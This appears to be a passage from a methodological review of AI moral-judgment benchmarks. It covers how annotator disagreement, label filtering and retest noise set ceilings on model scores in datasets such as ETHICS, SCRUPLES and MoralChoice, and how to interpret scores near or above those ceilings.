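The second method needs no search. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) uses the choices ten people made between the same pairs of sentences. Predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine gives a lower limit for the ceiling. Predicting it from the majority of all ten, including that person, gives the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on those answers. With five labels per item, this method would put the one-label ceiling of the invented test set between 83.0% and 87.9%,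 compared with the true 86.0%.

Every estimation method needs votes collected under the same conditions as the gold labels. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset in which the estimated lowest possible error was higher than a real model's error. The voters had seen shrunken versions of the images, while the original labels came from full-size ones. A benchmark builder who estimates a ceiling from crowdworkers' votes and then scores models against ethicists' labels would make the same mistake.

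### The limit on correlation

When annotators give ratings instead of verdicts, researchers often score a model by how well its ratings correlate with theirs. Suppose the panel's average for each item is the population's true average plus random error, and R is the reliability of the panel's averages. A model that knew every true average would then have the following correlation with the panel:

highest correlation = √R

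*SCRIBE* (2026) and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) both calculate their ceilings this way. A reliability of .66 allows a correlation of at most .81. If single ratings have a reliability of .40, the maximum correlation is .63 with one annotator per item, .88 with the average of five and .96 with the average of twenty.

When models are scored by correlation, using the reliability of the ratings as the ceiling, instead of its square root, is the same mistake as treating agreement between raters as the ceiling. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compares models with people's ratings of the emotions that images evoke. Its ceiling is the correlation between the averages of two random halves of the raters, which was .69 for arousal. That is too low, because both halves contain noise and each has only half of the raters. The Spearman-Brown formula turns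 .69 into a reliability of .82 for the full panel, and the square root of that is .90. The models scored well below even .69 on arousal, so they had more room to improve than the published comparison suggests.

A model whose own ratings change from run to run has a lower limit. As *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) explains, noise on both sides weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the model)

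If the labels have a reliability of .66 and the model's ratings have a reliability of .90, a true correlation of 1 would appear as .77. Averaging the model's ratings over several runs raises this most of the way to .81, the value it would reach if the model's ratings were perfectly reliable.

### Which noise limits which target

The average retest correlation for the six sacrificial dilemmas was also .66, but this one compares people with one another on the same dilemma. Predictions of which participants will rate an act more harshly on a given day can therefore reach a correlation of at most .81. This does not limit how well a model can predict the average rating of each act, because the daily fluctuations of hundreds of people largely cancel out.

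The same distinction applies to yes-or-no verdicts. The table below assumes that 70% of the population usually thinks an act is wrong. The last column also assumes that people depart from their usual answer 7.6% of the time, the lowest rate that fits the retests of those dilemmas. In the first two rows, the oracle also knows the person's usual answer.

| Label to predict | Ceiling if nobody wavers | Ceiling if everyone wavers |
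|---|---|---|
| One known person's answer today | 100% | 92.4% |
| The same person's majority answer over three sessions | 100% | 98.4% |
| A random person's answer | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| The majority of three random people | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| The majority of 101 random people | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Retest instability is the only limit on predicting someone whose usual answers the oracle knows. For a random person, disagreement between people lowers accuracy far more than instability does, and in a vote of 101 people neither has much effect on an item this clear. Instability can still bias a large vote if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 55% of people usually think an act is wrong but depart from that view 20% of the time, while the other 45% depart from theirs only 5% of the time. Then only 46% of the recorded answers will be "wrong", and a large panel will reliably produce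 the opposite of the majority's usual view.

When software has to give everyone the same answer, disagreement limits its score however many people vote. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures this limit by comparing a model's answers with each annotator's primary label, the answer that person usually gives. Gordon and colleagues estimate how often people depart from their primary labels, using questions that annotators answered more than once where such data exist, and remove that variation so that only stable disagreement remains. On online comments labelled for toxicity, models had reached an AUC of .95 against the combined labels. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a model that reproduced every combined label perfectly would score only .73 against the individual annotators' primary labels.

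## What existing datasets did with disagreement

Estimating a ceiling requires the votes on each item, but several well-known moral datasets include only the winning answer. Some also exclude the items that divided people. Almost every one of these datasets would have treated the invented birthday item, on which seven voters split 4 to 3, in a different way.

### ETHICS

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted ETHICS to contain no moral dilemmas. Its more than 130,000 examples cover everyday right and wrong (commonsense morality), justice, duties (deontology), character traits (virtue) and the pleasantness of situations (utilitarianism). Online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of them, and the researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Other workers then relabelled the examples, under rules that differed between the parts. The table's last three columns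 show how often a label that most of the population favours would pass each rule, depending on the size of the majority. The bottom row shows a stricter rule for comparison.

| Part | Rule for keeping a label | 95% majority | 80% majority | 60% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, justice, deontology | At least 4 of 5 agree | 98% | 74% | 34% |
| Virtue | All 3 agree | 86% | 51% | 22% |
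| Utilitarianism (one comparison) | At least 4 of 7 agree | over 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Not used in ETHICS | All 5 agree | 77% | 33% | 8% |

An item on which a fifth of the population disagrees would pass a third of the time even if all five people had to agree, and it passes about three times in four under the actual rule. The utilitarianism rule removes few labels other than those most people reject.

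In the invented test set from the ceiling calculations, 60% of items have a 95% majority, 25% have an 80% majority and 15% have a 60% majority. If the builder applies such a filter and keeps only the items on which at least four of five people agree, 84% of the items survive. The share of close items, those with a 60% majority, falls from 15% to 8%, and the ceiling rises from 93.7% to 98.2%. However, one in five of the surviving close items has a label that most of the population rejects. The birthday item, for which 55% of the population blames the man, would survive 39% of the time, and in a third of those cases its label would be "not wrong".

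The votes used for filtering also overstate how much people agree. On the surviving items, those votes match the label 93% of the time, but a new person would match it only 89% of the time, since some items passed because five people happened to agree.

The longer commonsense examples came from the Reddit forum that SCRUPLES also used. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes, at least 95% of which agreed. They counted upvotes on comments that gave a verdict as votes. With 100 independent votes, this filter would be much stricter than the five-person filter, and a post on which 90% of readers agree would pass only 6% of the time. But one person can upvote several comments, and popular comments attract more readers, so 100 upvotes may represent far fewer than 100 independent opinions.

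Hendrycks and colleagues tested the labels in another country by having ten English-speaking workers in India judge each short commonsense example in the test set. The majority verdict matched the label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings. Chance probably explains some too, since on the filtered version of the invented test set, a second panel of ten from the same population would match only about 97% of the labels. Without a second American panel for comparison, nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is cultural. The 93.9% figure is also not the ceiling for a model that predicts American verdicts.

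Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the models of 2020 were well below "the performance ceiling" but gave no figure for it. Other researchers can't easily supply one. The original labels were not saved, so Machidon and colleagues had to collect new verdicts to find out how often people agree on the items.

ETHICS also has a "Hard Test" set, made up of the examples that two small language models did worst on. This method removes items that a model can answer from superficial cues, but it may also concentrate label errors, since a correct answer to a mislabelled item is scored as wrong and the item then appears hard. If 3% of all candidates were mislabelled, and 60% of those ended up in the hardest fifth, 9% of the hard set would be mislabelled.

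### Scoring related items together

In the justice, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS, a model scores only if it classifies every item in a group of related items correctly. For example, four statements about what someone deserves may differ in only a few words. The aim is to stop a model from scoring by reacting to single words, but the method also multiplies the effect of label noise. If the oracle matches 95% of individual labels and its misses are independent, its score on groups of four is:

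.95 × .95 × .95 × .95 = .81

Assuming that misses are independent gives a ceiling close to the lowest possible one. The ceiling would be 80% if no group contained more than one miss, and 95% if misses always affected all four statements in a group. Misses probably cluster to some extent, since four statements about one situation can share the same ambiguity.

Scoring items in groups also makes models look worse than scoring them one at a time. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built *JETHICS*, a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples with the same design. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged .713 on it, and they concluded that the model had room to improve. Its lowest score was .445, on virtue, where it had to get five items right at once. If its errors were independent, it classified about 85% of the single items correctly. Converting all the grouped scores the same way raises the average from .71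 to about .90. There may still be room to improve, but much of the apparent shortfall comes from the scoring.

### Philosophers relabel ETHICS

In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled 100 randomly chosen prompts from each of three categories. Both have professional training in philosophy, which they argue makes their labels more expert than the crowdworkers'. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals for samples of 100.

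| Finding | Share of prompts | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism: they disagreed with the label | 19% | 13% to 28% |
| Utilitarianism: the prompt needs more context | 17% | 11% to 26% |
| Deontology: the prompt needs more context | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| Deontology: the prompt does not test ethics | 18% | 12% to 27% |

The last row covers prompts that a reader can answer just by knowing what is physically impossible. The first two rows may overlap, so adding them could overstate the share of faulty utilitarianism prompts.

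The 19% is a disagreement rate, not an error rate. Workers had ranked situations by how pleasant a typical American would find them, and training in philosophy gives nobody special authority on that. If 81% of the population agreed with each label, every label would match the majority view, and the average person would still disagree with 19% of them. But this part had the most lenient filter, so it probably contains more close and mislabelled items than the others.

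Low scores on the utilitarianism part of ETHICS therefore have more than one possible explanation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had four open-weight models label ETHICS items without human examples. Utilitarianism was the hardest part for all four. Mistral 7B matched 96% of the commonsense labels but only 60% of the utilitarianism ones. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. However, the task is only to pick which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it, so noisy labels may be part of the reason. They can't be the whole reason, because the larger Llama 3.1 70B matched 82%.

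Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's more basic objection is that the categories do not test the theories they are named after. Utilitarians disagree about whether pleasure is all that matters. Deontology prompts test whether a model knows the duties that come with a role or a request, but a utilitarian can accept the same duties because following them has good results. Even perfectly reliable labels would not fix this problem, because the theories differ in their reasons for a rule and the prompts do not test those reasons.

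### SCRUPLES

Lourie and colleagues kept contested items and released the number of votes for each verdict, so the birthday item would have stayed in the dataset with its 4 to 3 tally. Besides the anecdotes, they built a set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, and five crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, all five chose telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library over putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. For each development and test pair, the researchers collected labels from five more people to estimate human performance.

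They calculated ceilings with BEST, their method for estimating the oracle's score from vote counts. The table shows test-set macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

| | Human | Ceiling | Best model in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real anecdotes, five verdicts | .490 | .707 | .305 |
| Pairs of actions, two verdicts | .804 | .846 | .783 |

The human score is .217 below the ceiling on the anecdotes but only .042 below it on the pairs, so using human performance as the limit for the anecdotes would have set it far too low. The model scores are now only of historical interest because they come from small models that predate modern chatbots.

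Macro F1 makes the anecdotes look especially noisy because it weights every verdict equally. "Everybody is wrong" received 4.8% of the votes in the development set and "need more information" 2.1%, yet each counts as much as "the other person is wrong", which received 54.4%. A score of .490 therefore does not mean that people match the gold label 49% of the time. Macro F1 also makes the ceiling of .707 less certain. The oracle always gives the most likely verdict, which Lourie and colleagues note is not the best strategy for every metric, so a predictor that guessed rare verdicts a little more often might score higher.

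Forum readers could see other people's comments before voting, although these appeared below the reply box, so their votes may not be independent. For the pairs, Lourie and colleagues screened workers with MACE, which may have excluded careful people with unusual moral views as well as careless ones. If so, the workers who remained don't represent the general population, and the ceiling of .846 is too high for it.

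*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 22,451 dilemmas posted to the same forum between July and December 2024 and kept every commenter's yes-or-no judgment. Each dilemma has a consensus level, from .5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. A researcher can therefore apply the 95% rule from ETHICS, a looser rule or none.

### Social Chemistry 101 and the Commonsense Norm Bank

For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write short rules for everyday situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They collected 292,000 rules and 365,000 sets of annotations, an average of 1.25 per rule, so most rules had a single annotator.

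These annotators recorded the judgment that the rule's author had expressed, rather than their own view of whether the act was wrong. They then estimated how many people would agree with it, choosing among five ranges from under 1% to over 90%. Contested rules therefore stayed in the dataset, marked as controversial. For example, an annotator might choose "about 50%" for "It's wrong to cancel on your family for a friend". That is one person's guess about public opinion, and many annotators may be wrong in the same way. It can't be used to calculate how often a new annotator would agree.

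The exception in *Social Chemistry 101* is a group of 400 rules, each annotated by 50 people. These rules could support a ceiling, but only for predicting people's estimates of agreement and the other annotations. With 50 answers per rule, the standard error of the share who chose a given answer is at most about seven percentage points. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) used these rules to compare models with different groups of annotators. The dataset's public release does not include the annotators' demographics, so the researchers had to get them from its creators.

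The Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million examples used to train Delphi, combines *Social Chemistry 101*, the commonsense part of ETHICS and several other datasets. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, its builders used templates to turn the source examples into questions and answers, and generated logically paired statements for the yes-or-no items. If a source label is wrong, both statements in the pair may be wrong, so 1.7 million examples represent far fewer independent judgments. The sources also treated disagreement differently. ETHICS filtered its labels and *Social Chemistry 101* used single annotations, so a single ceiling for the whole collection would be an average that describes neither dataset.

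### MoralChoice and JETHICS

MoralChoice separates clear cases from contested ones. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had GPT-4 generate 1,142 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. They removed duplicates, incoherent items and scenarios that at least two of three annotators found ambiguous, which left 687. All three annotators agreed about 90% of the time on whether the better action was clearly preferable.

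The question may have encouraged agreement, because it asked whether "action 1" was clearly preferred, and action 1 was always the better one by design. But an annotator who answered "no" might still have slightly favoured action 1. The ceiling for choosing between the two actions in these scenarios is therefore probably close to 100%.

The other 680 scenarios are deliberately ambiguous. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. The annotators recorded which of ten moral rules each action broke, but not which action they preferred, and all three agreed on about 70% of these labels. The birthday item would fit in this half, with a label recording a broken promise and no verdict on the man. Without a preferred answer, a model's accuracy can't be measured, so there is no ceiling to estimate. Scherrer and colleagues used the scenarios to test whether models were uncertain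 where people were expected to be, but they had judged for themselves which scenarios were ambiguous. A survey might have found a large majority for one action in some of them.

Other researchers still use these datasets. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested models on MoralChoice, the Norm Bank and 250 Reddit dilemmas. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used only those scenarios from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice where annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the relevant rule. This filter makes the rule labels more reliable without requiring agreement on which action to take.

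For JETHICS, three or four crowdworkers checked each proposed label, and the builders excluded items on which the checkers were split. Kappa ranged from .59 to .78 in every category except utilitarianism, where it was .18. Takeshita and Rzepka attribute the low figure to people's different ideas of well-being, and argue that excluding split items protected the dataset's quality.

The low kappa could also have come from the checking task itself. The checkers judged whether a proposed label was appropriate, and if almost all of the labels were, kappa could be low despite high raw agreement. GPT-4o matched 93.4% of the utilitarianism labels, which would be very unlikely if they were close to random. Without the raw agreement, a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the filter.

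Some of the remaining labels are specific to Japanese culture. In one example, someone sings the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. The label is "unacceptable", but GPT-4o answered "acceptable". Agreement among a few Japanese workers is good evidence of a local norm, but a panel from another country might have agreed just as strongly on the opposite answer.

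### Newer datasets from 2026

Builders of newer datasets have begun to record ambiguity separately from disagreement. For *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), three people each rated 229 acts without seeing the benchmark's labels and marked whether each act was ambiguous. The study reports agreement separately for unanimous acts and for acts that nobody marked as ambiguous. Twenty of the acts were reference points for the study's scale of moral intensity. Two of these did not match the human median, so the researchers repeated one of their main comparisons without those two.

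*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) accepts an item only if at least two thirds of annotators choose the intended better option, at least two thirds agree on what kind of standard applies (moral, etiquette and so on), and fewer than half flag the item as unclear. This rule can reject a badly written item even when annotators agree on it.

A two-thirds rule is not equally strict for every panel size. A panel of three needs two matching votes, while panels of five and six both need four. If 80% of people favor one answer to an item, that answer would get enough votes 90% of the time with three annotators, 74% with five and 90% with six. A builder who adds annotators partway through could therefore unintentionally change which items are kept.

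Agreement can also be high because the annotators wrote the items. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) includes 200 pairs in which a small edit to an ETHICS scenario either reverses the moral label or leaves it unchanged. Three of the paper's authors created the pairs, then classified them independently, and all three agreed on 193 (Fleiss' kappa = .953). They disagreed, for example, about whether crushing a mosquito instead of a snail reverses the verdict. All three are computer scientists in the United States who knew what the edits were supposed to do. Outside annotators would probably agree less, so the high kappa mainly shows that the authors applied their own criteria consistently.

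### Whether to delete contested items

The main argument for deleting contested items is that the remaining mistakes are easier to interpret. If 98% of people think an act is wrong and a model approves of it, human disagreement is a poor explanation for the error. On the invented test set, filtering left 1.8 points of unavoidable error instead of 6.3, so a model that scored 90% would clearly have failed on a substantial number of items. Deletion also removes many items that divide people only because a fact is missing or the wording is confusing. A developer who wants to catch gross errors before releasing a model has good reason to use a filtered test.

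Removing contested cases means the benchmark no longer tests hard judgment. People are more likely to want advice about whether to cancel a family dinner than about whether to run over a pedestrian. A filtered set also can't show whether a model can identify contested questions, and high accuracy on clear cases does not guarantee that it can. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts on which 40% to 60% of votes went each way, and tested whether models' predictions were less confident on these than on clear cases. RoBERTa-large matched 90.4% of the commonsense labels, but its AUROC for telling contested cases from clear ones was only 69%, where 50% is chance. ALBERT-xxlarge matched 85.1% and had an AUROC of 56%. Current models may do much better.

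Deleting disputed items also favours the views of whoever did the filtering. An item stays if the panel agrees on it, even if the panel is unrepresentative and another community would agree on the opposite answer, but it is removed if the panel reflects a real division. The dataset can therefore make a population look more united than it is. Kappa was about .32 for the unfiltered dilemmas in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, against .755 for the filtered ETHICS items that Machidon and colleagues relabelled. The annotators and questions also differed, but filtering probably explains a good part of the gap.

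Much of this conflict disappears if the builder keeps the votes and moves contested items to a separate part of the benchmark. Researchers can then measure clear errors on one part and how well a model predicts disagreement on the other, and anyone who dislikes the threshold can choose a different one. This costs little more than deletion, since the builder has already paid for the labels. The separate part needs more votes per item, though, because five votes are too few to distinguish an item that splits 60 to 40 from one that splits 80 to 20.

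Even complete vote counts would not show whether the same people would vote the same way again. The papers that introduced ETHICS, SCRUPLES, *Social Chemistry 101*, MoralChoice and JETHICS report no retest of their annotators. This is typical of the field, as very few of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had measured retest reliability. One said, "I don't know that that's ever been done," and another called it "low-hanging fruit" for checking an annotator's quality.

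| Dataset | Who labelled | Labels per item | Contested items | Record of disagreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | English-speaking crowdworkers; Reddit users | 3 to 7; at least 100 upvotes for Reddit posts | Deleted, except about 1,000 set aside | Original labels not saved | Unknown; about 81% for groups of four if single labels allow 95% |
| SCRUPLES, anecdotes | Reddit users | Median of 8 | Kept | Vote counts | F1 of .707 |
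| SCRUPLES, pairs | Screened crowdworkers | 5, plus 5 for development and test pairs | Kept | Vote counts | F1 of .846 |
| *Social Chemistry 101* | Crowdworkers, on North American norms | Mostly 1; 50 for 400 rules | Kept and marked | Estimated agreement; repeated annotations for some rules | Possible only for rules with several annotators |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Annotators of the source datasets | Varies by source | Varies by source | Varies by source | No single figure |
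| MoralChoice, clear half | Mostly US annotators | 3 | Deleted | Overall agreement rates | Probably close to 100% |
| MoralChoice, ambiguous half | Mostly US annotators | 3, on broken rules only | Kept by design | Agreement on broken rules | None, because there is no preferred answer |
| JETHICS | Japanese crowdworkers | 3 or 4 | Deleted if split | Kappa for each category | Unknown |

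## Interpreting a model's score near the ceiling

Machidon and colleagues relabelled 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the dataset's five parts. They left out items that a model could answer from facts or wording alone, a weakness that Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin had found in the original set. Three people judged each item, and any two of them gave the same answer 88.1% of the time.

Three leading models from 2025 matched the majority verdict at nearly the same rate: Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. Newer models exist, so these figures are more useful as an example of how to read a score than as a measure of current AI.

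### How much room the scores leave

With three votes per item, a pairwise agreement of 88.1% is consistent with any ceiling from 88.1% to 98.8%, by the formulas for yes-or-no items given earlier. The ceiling is 88.1% if people agree completely on about three quarters of the items and split evenly on the rest, in which case the models have already reached it. If every item splits about 94 to 6, the ceiling is 98.8% and the models fall ten points short. The actual ceiling is probably somewhere between these values. BEST, the method of Lourie and colleagues, would give a rough estimate of 94% if both answers were equally common. All the votes came from five people with a broadly Central European background, so even the range may not hold for a wider population.

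The scores are also too close to rank the three models. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and only about three items separate the first model from the third. Two of these models typically disagreed on about 44 of the 500 items, and exactly one of them matched the majority each time. If chance decided which one matched, one model would often lead by at least three items.

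Lower scores are easier to interpret. Two versions of GaMS, an open model built for Slovene, matched the majority on 80% of items. That is eight points below even the lowest possible ceiling, so human disagreement can't explain the whole shortfall. Gemma 12B scored 78.5% overall, largely because it matched only 50.5% of the utilitarianism labels, about what guessing would achieve. On justice items, the three leading models scored 82% to 88%, compared with 91% to 94% on commonsense items. People may disagree more about what someone deserves, but Machidon and colleagues report agreement on verdicts only for all five parts together, so readers can't check whether this explains the gap.

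The published kappas favour the models largely because they are based on different levels of chance agreement. The models' kappas with the majority are .849 to .857, while the annotators' kappa with one another is .755. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 22% for the model figures and 51% for the human one. At 51%, Claude's kappa would be about .77, barely above the annotators'.

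### What "better than human" means

All three models scored above 88.1%, the rate at which two people agree with each other. This doesn't show that the models agree with people more than people agree with one another, because the models were scored against the majority of three people, which is steadier than one person's judgment. Another person from the same population would match that majority on 88.1% to 92.6% of items, depending on how disagreement is spread. The models may therefore be slightly better than an extra annotator or about four points worse.

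A fairer test also compares the model with individual annotators. The three annotators split 2 to 1 on about 18% of the items. A model that disagrees with the majority on one of these items still agrees with one annotator, whereas a model that misses a unanimous item agrees with none. Claude's agreement with individual annotators therefore depends on how many of its misses were on split items.

| | All misses on split items | All misses on unanimous items |
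|---|---|---|
| Claude matches the majority | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude matches one annotator | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| Two annotators match each other | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Claude missed about 55 items. If the annotators were unanimous on more than about 17 of them, Claude agreed with individual annotators less than they agreed with one another. The leading models missed at least one unanimous item, in which a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. None of the three models found this reasonable, though all three annotators did.

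Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with humans like for like on political texts. The three researchers classified 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and gave 13 models the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed more on the texts that divided the human coders. The results may differ for moral verdicts, since better instructions can settle what counts as a security threat but not whether promises to family come first.

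The strongest claims of superhuman agreement are about matching average ratings. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various acts are in various situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. The predictions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were closer than the ratings of 96% to 99% of participants.

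The researchers asked the models to predict the average rating, but asked each person for their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is an estimate of a shared norm. That is plausible for chewing gum in church but much less so for the birthday dinner, where someone who blames nobody may know that most people would blame the man. A fair comparison on moral items would also ask people to predict the majority's judgment.

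A model can also beat every individual and still score below the ceiling. GPT-4.5 predicted an average of 3.02 on the ten-point scale for waving to a friend in one's own room, but the actual average was 7.72. None of the averages had a standard error above .53, so noise in the ratings can't account for that gap, and the oracle would not make such a mistake. An individual's ratings include that person's quirks, which averaging mostly removes, so a model can come closer to the average than any individual without having better moral judgment.

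### Ranking models among annotators

Skorski and Landowska compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with the people who had marked moral foundations in tweets, news and Reddit comments. The models typically ranked in the top quarter on balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often an annotator marks a foundation that is present and how often they leave an absent one unmarked.

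Individual results varied a lot. On tweets, which had 23 annotators, Claude's percentile ranged from 71 for fairness to 100 for sanctity. DeepSeek and Llama each ranked below all six human coders at judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content.

Using balanced accuracy as the metric helped the models, because it gives equal weight to the rates of missed foundations and false positives even when a foundation is rare. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the foundations that were present, compared with 52.7% for people, but they wrongly marked 16.1% of absent ones, compared with 10.1% for people. If a foundation appears in 10% of texts, these rates mean that the average person classifies 86% of texts correctly and the average model 84%. The models have higher plain accuracy only if the foundation appears in more than about 15% of texts.

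The evaluation is also partly circular, because Skorski and Landowska added each model to the pool of annotators before estimating the true labels, so its answers helped to set the standard for judging it. The news texts averaged only 1.3 human labels each, which gave a model's answers considerable influence. However, an independent expert reviewed selected texts in which the models had found more moral content than people had, and agreed with the models' labels in most cases.

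Even a reliable top-quarter rank would not show that a model judges acts better than most people do. The task was to recognize when a text appeals to loyalty or care, and someone can do that well while having terrible views about either. The rank also measures only how closely the model matches a consensus.

### Same verdicts, different grounds

The three leading models in the study by Machidon and colleagues agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, more often than the annotators did. This doesn't make them more accurate, since models with similar training can share mistakes. On average, a pair of them both missed the label on about 35 items, compared with about six if their misses had been independent. Some of those labels may have depended on which three people happened to vote, and others may reflect a real difference between the models and the annotators. New votes on these items would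 help distinguish these cases.

A high average can also hide a group of items on which models disagree. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance, though the researchers had grouped those scenarios together because the models disagreed about them.

Machidon and colleagues also asked people and models to give reasons for their verdicts. In one item, a driver is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and answers no, because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about excuses, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant", at 38%, but the leading models chose "morally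 wrong" 57% of the time. When explaining why an act was wrong, models cited disrespect more often than people did, and broken promises less often.

But people also disagreed with each other about reasons. Two annotators gave the same main reason for a verdict on an excuse 63% of the time, compared with 54% for a model and an annotator. On justice items, the figures were 73% and 65%. Models therefore matched an annotator's reason only slightly less often than another annotator did. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the verdict.

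Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. In their earlier work, five older models had ranked the physician's moral character across versions of the story as people did, but had attributed kinder motives. When the physician reported the fraud, all four newer models rated concern for others as a stronger motive than people did, by 0.6 to 1.6 points on a six-point scale. They rated self-interest and the wish to harm the colleague as weaker motives than people did. The people may have been too cynical. But a benchmark that only scored judgments of whether the physician acted rightly would probably miss the difference, which could matter in a story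 where the verdict depends on the motive.

### How the match changes as people divide

Machidon and colleagues do not report the models' results on unanimous and split items separately. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, does compare levels of consensus. They kept 1,618 of the real dilemmas they had collected from Reddit, divided almost equally among five levels of agreement. Each dilemma had about 32 yes-or-no judgments from people. They asked ten models, all now old, for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the models with the share from people.

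The models performed almost as well as people on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and the gap widened as consensus fell. The table compares the models' results with two simple strategies, assuming the dilemmas are spread evenly within each level of consensus.

| | Average gap, in points | Gap where 50% to 60% of people agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 25 | about 34 |
| Answers drawn from all the models | 22 | about 30 |
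| Always giving the majority's answer | 25 | 45 |
| Always predicting an even split | 25 | 5 |

The GPT models' average gap is no smaller than that of a predictor that outputs 50% for every dilemma, and it is the same as that of one that always identifies the majority's answer. The average alone is therefore very little evidence of a model's knowledge, and only the breakdown by consensus distinguishes these cases.

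Firm verdicts would also produce a widening gap. If people split 55 to 45 and a model gives the majority's answer all 32 times, it is 45 points off the human split, although it would earn full marks on a benchmark with majority labels. Russo and colleagues report that on the most divided dilemmas the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". This is a failure if the labels represent the distribution of opinion, but if they represent the majority, a model loses points only when it chooses the less popular side.

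Models may recognise some questions that divide people when the answer format allows it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "unknown" to questions about court opinions, and they did so more often where the human annotators disagreed. Instability in a model's verdicts is another clue that a question is divided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that edits to a story changed a model's verdict mostly when its verdicts on the original had already varied.

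### When a score exceeds the ceiling

Ushio and colleagues suggest that a score above the ceiling may mean the model was trained on the test set. Other possible explanations are that the model scored that high by chance, that it learned the habits of particular annotators, or that the estimate of the ceiling is too low.

An evaluator can check whether a score above the ceiling is luck by comparing the excess with the standard error. On 500 items, a one-point excess could easily be chance. Reporting only the best of many prompts also inflates the score. If ten equally good prompts had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best would look about two points better than it is, on average. Prompts tested on the same items share much of their error, so the real effect should be smaller.

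If luck is an unlikely explanation, two more tests help distinguish the other three. In the first, new people from the same population label the old items. In the second, the original annotators label new items of the same kind.

| Cause of the high score | New annotators, old items | Original annotators, new items |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked labels | Score falls | Score falls |
| Learned annotator habits | Score falls | Score stays high |
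| Ceiling estimate too low | Score stays high | Score stays high |

The first test gives a clearer sign of leaked labels if the evaluator looks only at items on which the old and new majorities differ. If both panels are the same size, a model exposed to neither set of labels should match each panel on about half of these items. On 500 items like those in the invented test set, two panels of three would differ on about 62. If a model matched the old panel on 45 of these, instead of about 31, its answers would almost certainly reflect some information about the old labels.

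The 2025 models can't have memorised the votes that Machidon and colleagues collected, but they may well have seen the original ETHICS labels, which have been public since 2020. Checking whether the models match the votes or the labels where these differ would help show whether they memorised the labels, but it wouldn't settle the question. The original annotators came from different countries than the new voters, and models trained largely on American text might match the original labels for that reason instead.

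Making small edits to the test items is an easier way to check whether a model has memorized the answers. *ProMoral-Bench* tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on short everyday items. Using the best of ten prompts for each model, they matched 92% to 96% of the original labels. On edited versions, with the prompts that held up best, accuracy mostly fell by two to five points. Half of the edits reverse the label, so a model that repeated memorized answers would have failed on most of that half. Memorization can therefore explain only a small part of these scores.

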